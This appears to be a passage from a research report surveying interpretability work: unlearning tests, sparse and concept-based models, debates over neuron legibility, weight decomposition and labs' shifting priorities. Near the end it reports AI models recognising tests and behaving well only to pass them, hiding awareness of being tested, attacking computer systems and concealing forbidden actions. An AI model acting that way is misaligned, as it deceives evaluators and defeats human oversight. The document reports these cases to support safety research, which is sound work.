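Another possibility is that some correct answers are easier to recognise when the model compares whole texts, perhaps because they sound more plausible than the wrong ones. A model that never trained on the relevant material might then rank the correct answers first more than one time in four. The best comparison is therefore with such a model. If an unlearned model ranks the correct answers no better than this model, there is much better reason to believe the knowledge is gone. The nine models that did not pass Shone and Dunlap's threshold for most questions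 might have lost the knowledge, or they might retain it in a form that this test also misses.

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge are more likely to succeed if they act before the model learns it, by filtering the pretraining data or using gradient routing. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model took much longer to relearn biology after strict filtering or routing than after a common unlearning method. The experiment used only one small model, and both approaches require developers to decide before training what to exclude.

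Hiding knowledge can still be useful when people can reach a model only through a company's service. It stops many of them from getting an answer, and the company can add other safeguards. It protects much less once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can change the model again.

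## How far these methods reach in large models

Most of the successful interventions so far changed a single trait, fact or skill. In February 2026, Goodfire likewise said its techniques could shape relatively simple behaviours, mostly by selecting what a model learns or unlearns, speeding up generalisation and rewiring small circuits. Broad traits, such as caution or a habit of writing long answers, were relatively easy to find and change. Goodfire's long-term goal is to specify complex computations with many interacting parts and have training reliably produce or remove them.

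Getting a model to use an intended abstraction often requires this more ambitious kind of control. Developers can push a model's activations in a direction associated with caution to make it more cautious, but to make it check the nesting of brackets, they need components that track every position and combine the results correctly.

### What a complex circuit would require

To specify a circuit like this in a frontier model, developers would have to

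- find the components that carry out the computation,
- describe them completely enough to know what a change would affect,
- keep the description up to date as training changes the model, and
- verify on new inputs that the model works as described.

Finding the components has become harder as people use models for longer tasks. The circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced short answers. A current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, call software tools and read the results. The usual gradient-based estimates of which components matter don't extend across the tokens a model has written, because the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities and a gradient can't pass through a random choice. Goodfire lists such long interactions among the main obstacles, as does Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

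A complete description is also out of reach for now. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of every activation, and the missing part can matter a great deal. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A circuit that spans several layers would need several autoencoders, which could increase the error. Researchers have since reduced the error, but Google DeepMind saw no sign that it would disappear.

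Goodfire suspects that keeping a description up to date may be the hardest part, because components can change their function during training and adapt to one another. The evidence is mixed. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed, the most important attention head lost much of its role while accuracy stayed high. But Goodfire's probes for false claims still worked after reinforcement learning, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. Both more encouraging results come from further training of a pretrained model, which probably changes it less than pretraining does.

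Verification is difficult because a circuit found on one set of prompts may not explain the model's behavior on another, and because models can compensate for damage. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the right answer's score. When researchers remove it, a second head that was contributing nothing adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks much less important than it was. Google DeepMind lists this *self-repair* as another obstacle.

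A readable description may not be more reliable on new inputs, either. Google DeepMind's team found that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features generally did not generalise better out-of-distribution than an ordinary probe, though they had expected it to because people could understand what it used.

### Training models to be legible

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training a model that is easier to understand. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. For example, if a neuron can read from 1,000 numbers in the residual stream and 99% of the weights are zero, it has about ten connections instead of 1,000.

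The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as ending quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For this task, the central mechanism needed just two neurons and two attention channels, which are single numbers within an attention head's computation. One neuron detects quotation marks and the other distinguishes single from double marks. The head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. This account covers the task in general, not just one prompt, and the whole circuit is small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

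These sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers doubted that anyone would ever pretrain a frontier model this way. At a given size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hoped eventually to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could teach researchers about larger models. They also had preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

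#### Concepts as part of the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs took a less restrictive approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to express its predictions in terms of labelled concepts. Its main part is a transformer, but it was trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

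This required labels for over a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. To produce them, the team generated hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label passages with those concepts.

Steerling has a concept module just before the step that computes the logits. In simplified form, the module writes the final activation as

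h = Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ + r,

where eᵢ is the direction for concept i, cᵢ is its strength, and r is everything that the labelled concepts don't cover. If W_y is the vector that converts activations into a score for token y, the logit is

h · W_y = Σᵢ cᵢ(eᵢ · W_y) + r · W_y.

Each concept's contribution to the score can therefore be calculated exactly. If a concept has a strength of 2 and its direction has an inner product of 1.5 with W_y, it adds 3 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by exactly 3. Developers can steer the model by changing a concept's strength, without first searching for its direction. They can also trace an output to related input tokens and training texts, and suppress the concept behind an unwanted answer.

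The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this to fall below 1% at the scale of frontier models. After training on 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training, so the team trained smaller models with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. As scale increased, the models predicted concepts better and relied on them more for their output. These results are encouraging, but extending the trend to frontier models is still an extrapolation.

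The exact calculation also covers only the steps after the transformer has computed how strongly each concept applies. A bracket model could have a concept labelled "properly nested" but compute its strength by counting brackets. Its predictions would then depend on the right concept, but steering that concept would not correct the faulty rule used to compute it. The sparse models make more of the computation visible, but for much smaller tasks.

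### Whether ordinary neurons are already legible

Special training would be less necessary if researchers could understand the neurons of ordinary models. They had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which is called *polysemanticity*. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, before they could study the network.

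*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by the Goodfire researcher Cammarata, disputes some of the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find that evidence and now thinks the researchers involved misread it. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an old image model, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata re-examined it and found that nothing later in the network reassembled the car feature. Changing the architecture, while keeping the same model size and training data, also made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

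According to Cammarata, neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each counts as a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one subject or several.

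#### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts on each pass raised its loss by only 2.9%. This means that on any one input, the model's performance depends mostly on a small share of these neurons. Different neurons are strong on different inputs, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of them.

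The damage from a 2.9% increase in loss depends on the starting loss. If the loss was 2, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. Bushnaq's earlier warning about autoencoders also applies here, that when a model already predicts text well, a small increase in loss can cancel the benefit of a lot of training.

Next, the researchers traced what made each neuron active and what later parts of the model did with its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, one for each role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several unrelated roles, but few enough to describe.

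Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested these descriptions. A judge model that read only the description could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

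The last two results are better evidence than the first, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "text about Colorado" could distinguish a neuron's active passages from most random text even if the neuron responded only to certain sentences about Colorado. The judge can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time for both active and inactive passages, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identified.

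#### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the theoretical companion to their work on fine-tuning and unlearning. They answered three objections to using neurons: a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, concepts may change their representation between layers, and facts are spread across many neurons.

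They again considered what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron that adds "John" in texts on two unrelated subjects therefore counts as having one function, because it adds the same thing in both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept the same meaning, so researchers may not need a new vocabulary for each layer.

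This agrees with Goodfire's conclusion, but the percentages measure different things. Cammarata estimated how many poles have one main function across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap asked how often a neuron performs two unrelated functions on the same input. A neuron with ten unrelated functions could pass the second test if it performed only one on any given input.

Most facts still depend on many neurons, which makes a whole circuit harder to specify correctly. Suppose each neuron's description is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The descriptions in a circuit of 44 neurons would all be correct about 10% of the time, and those in a circuit of 273 neurons less than once in a million. Some errors would be harmless, but a high success rate for single neurons doesn't guarantee a correct account of how they work together.

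#### The choice of texts

In a reply to Goodfire on 14 November, testingthewaters argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that the conclusion depends on which texts the researchers used. Developers most need interpretability when a model does something new, which is when an explanation that works on familiar text may be least reliable. testingthewaters suggested that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt.

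The reply lists several kinds of text for such a test:

- new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself
- strings of random words
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and written accounts of a model's intended character, which later training may have given special importance
- prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The objection includes no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on these texts. It identifies a gap in the evidence, much like the strings missing from the training data in the bracket task. Researchers could fill this gap by finalizing the descriptions in advance, then comparing the accuracy of their predictions on ordinary text and on each of these kinds of text. If the predictions were equally accurate, the case for neurons would be much stronger.

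### Decomposing the weights

Even a well-described neuron is not necessarily the right unit for understanding a computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split a model's weights into simpler parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each part reads one pattern, V_c, from its input and writes one pattern, U_c, to its output. For an input h, it contributes U_c(V_c · h), which is zero if V_c is absent from h.

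VPD looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on each input. Suppose a matrix has two parts, one that doubles the first number in the input and one that copies the second. For the input (3, 0), deleting the second part leaves the output unchanged at (6, 0), but for (3, 1), both parts are needed.

It also has to avoid a misleading kind of simplicity. Imagine three parts that add 5, 3 and −3 to an output.

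| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 5 |
| Only the part that adds 5 | 5 |
| The parts that add 5 and 3 | 8 |

If researchers always deleted the last two parts together, they would conclude that neither mattered. VPD searches for the combination of deletions that does the most damage, so it would find the one in the last row. Its training favours decompositions in which the parts labelled unnecessary can be removed in any combination. The strict variant of interchange training handled the same kind of cancellation by swapping parts separately.

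Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They could interpret many of the parts, including ones involved in closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". In the attention layers, a single part often spanned several heads, so counting heads may overstate how many separate mechanisms a circuit contains.

Because the parts belong to the model's actual weights, researchers can edit them directly. The team rewrote by hand part of the computation that predicts emotion words, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. This comes closer to specifying a circuit than adding a steering vector does, but it is a proof of concept in a very small model. The Qwen model in Goodfire's neuron study has more than 500 times as many parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the method remains practical and accurate at that size.

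### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It also thought that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models acting over many steps. More capable models had also made it possible to study problems such as deception directly.

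The team now starts from a problem that could affect the safety of future AI and chooses a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that shows whether a method makes progress on it. It tries simple methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

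This shows that a partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't establish that the researchers knew how the model recognised tests. They also acknowledge that such a vector could change behaviour through a side effect, which is hard to rule out.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around a practical benefit within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team behind the paper leaves some room for curiosity by recommending a limited period of exploration, about two weeks in its own case, before finding a task that tests whether the insight is real.

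Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes model cognition at other levels of detail.

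Lindsey's first reason is that safety work already needs interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents, and its activations may hold information missing from what it wrote.

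In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes a language model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. Training reduces the difference between h and R(D(h)), where h is the activation, D the describer and R the reconstructor. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented a belief that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. Such a tool can help developers catch a problem without identifying the circuit behind it, so it gives them little help in redesigning that circuit.

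Full reverse-engineering may still be possible, despite both changes of priorities. Google DeepMind's team wrote that it could not rule out success with more time and investment, and that others should not necessarily stop. The team also made its decision before the 2026 work on neurons and weights. Others are still interested in understanding whole networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

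Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious research by how well it performs on useful tasks. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap ran a first test of this kind on neurons, which they selected in open models to detect harmful text and steer behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and required no training.
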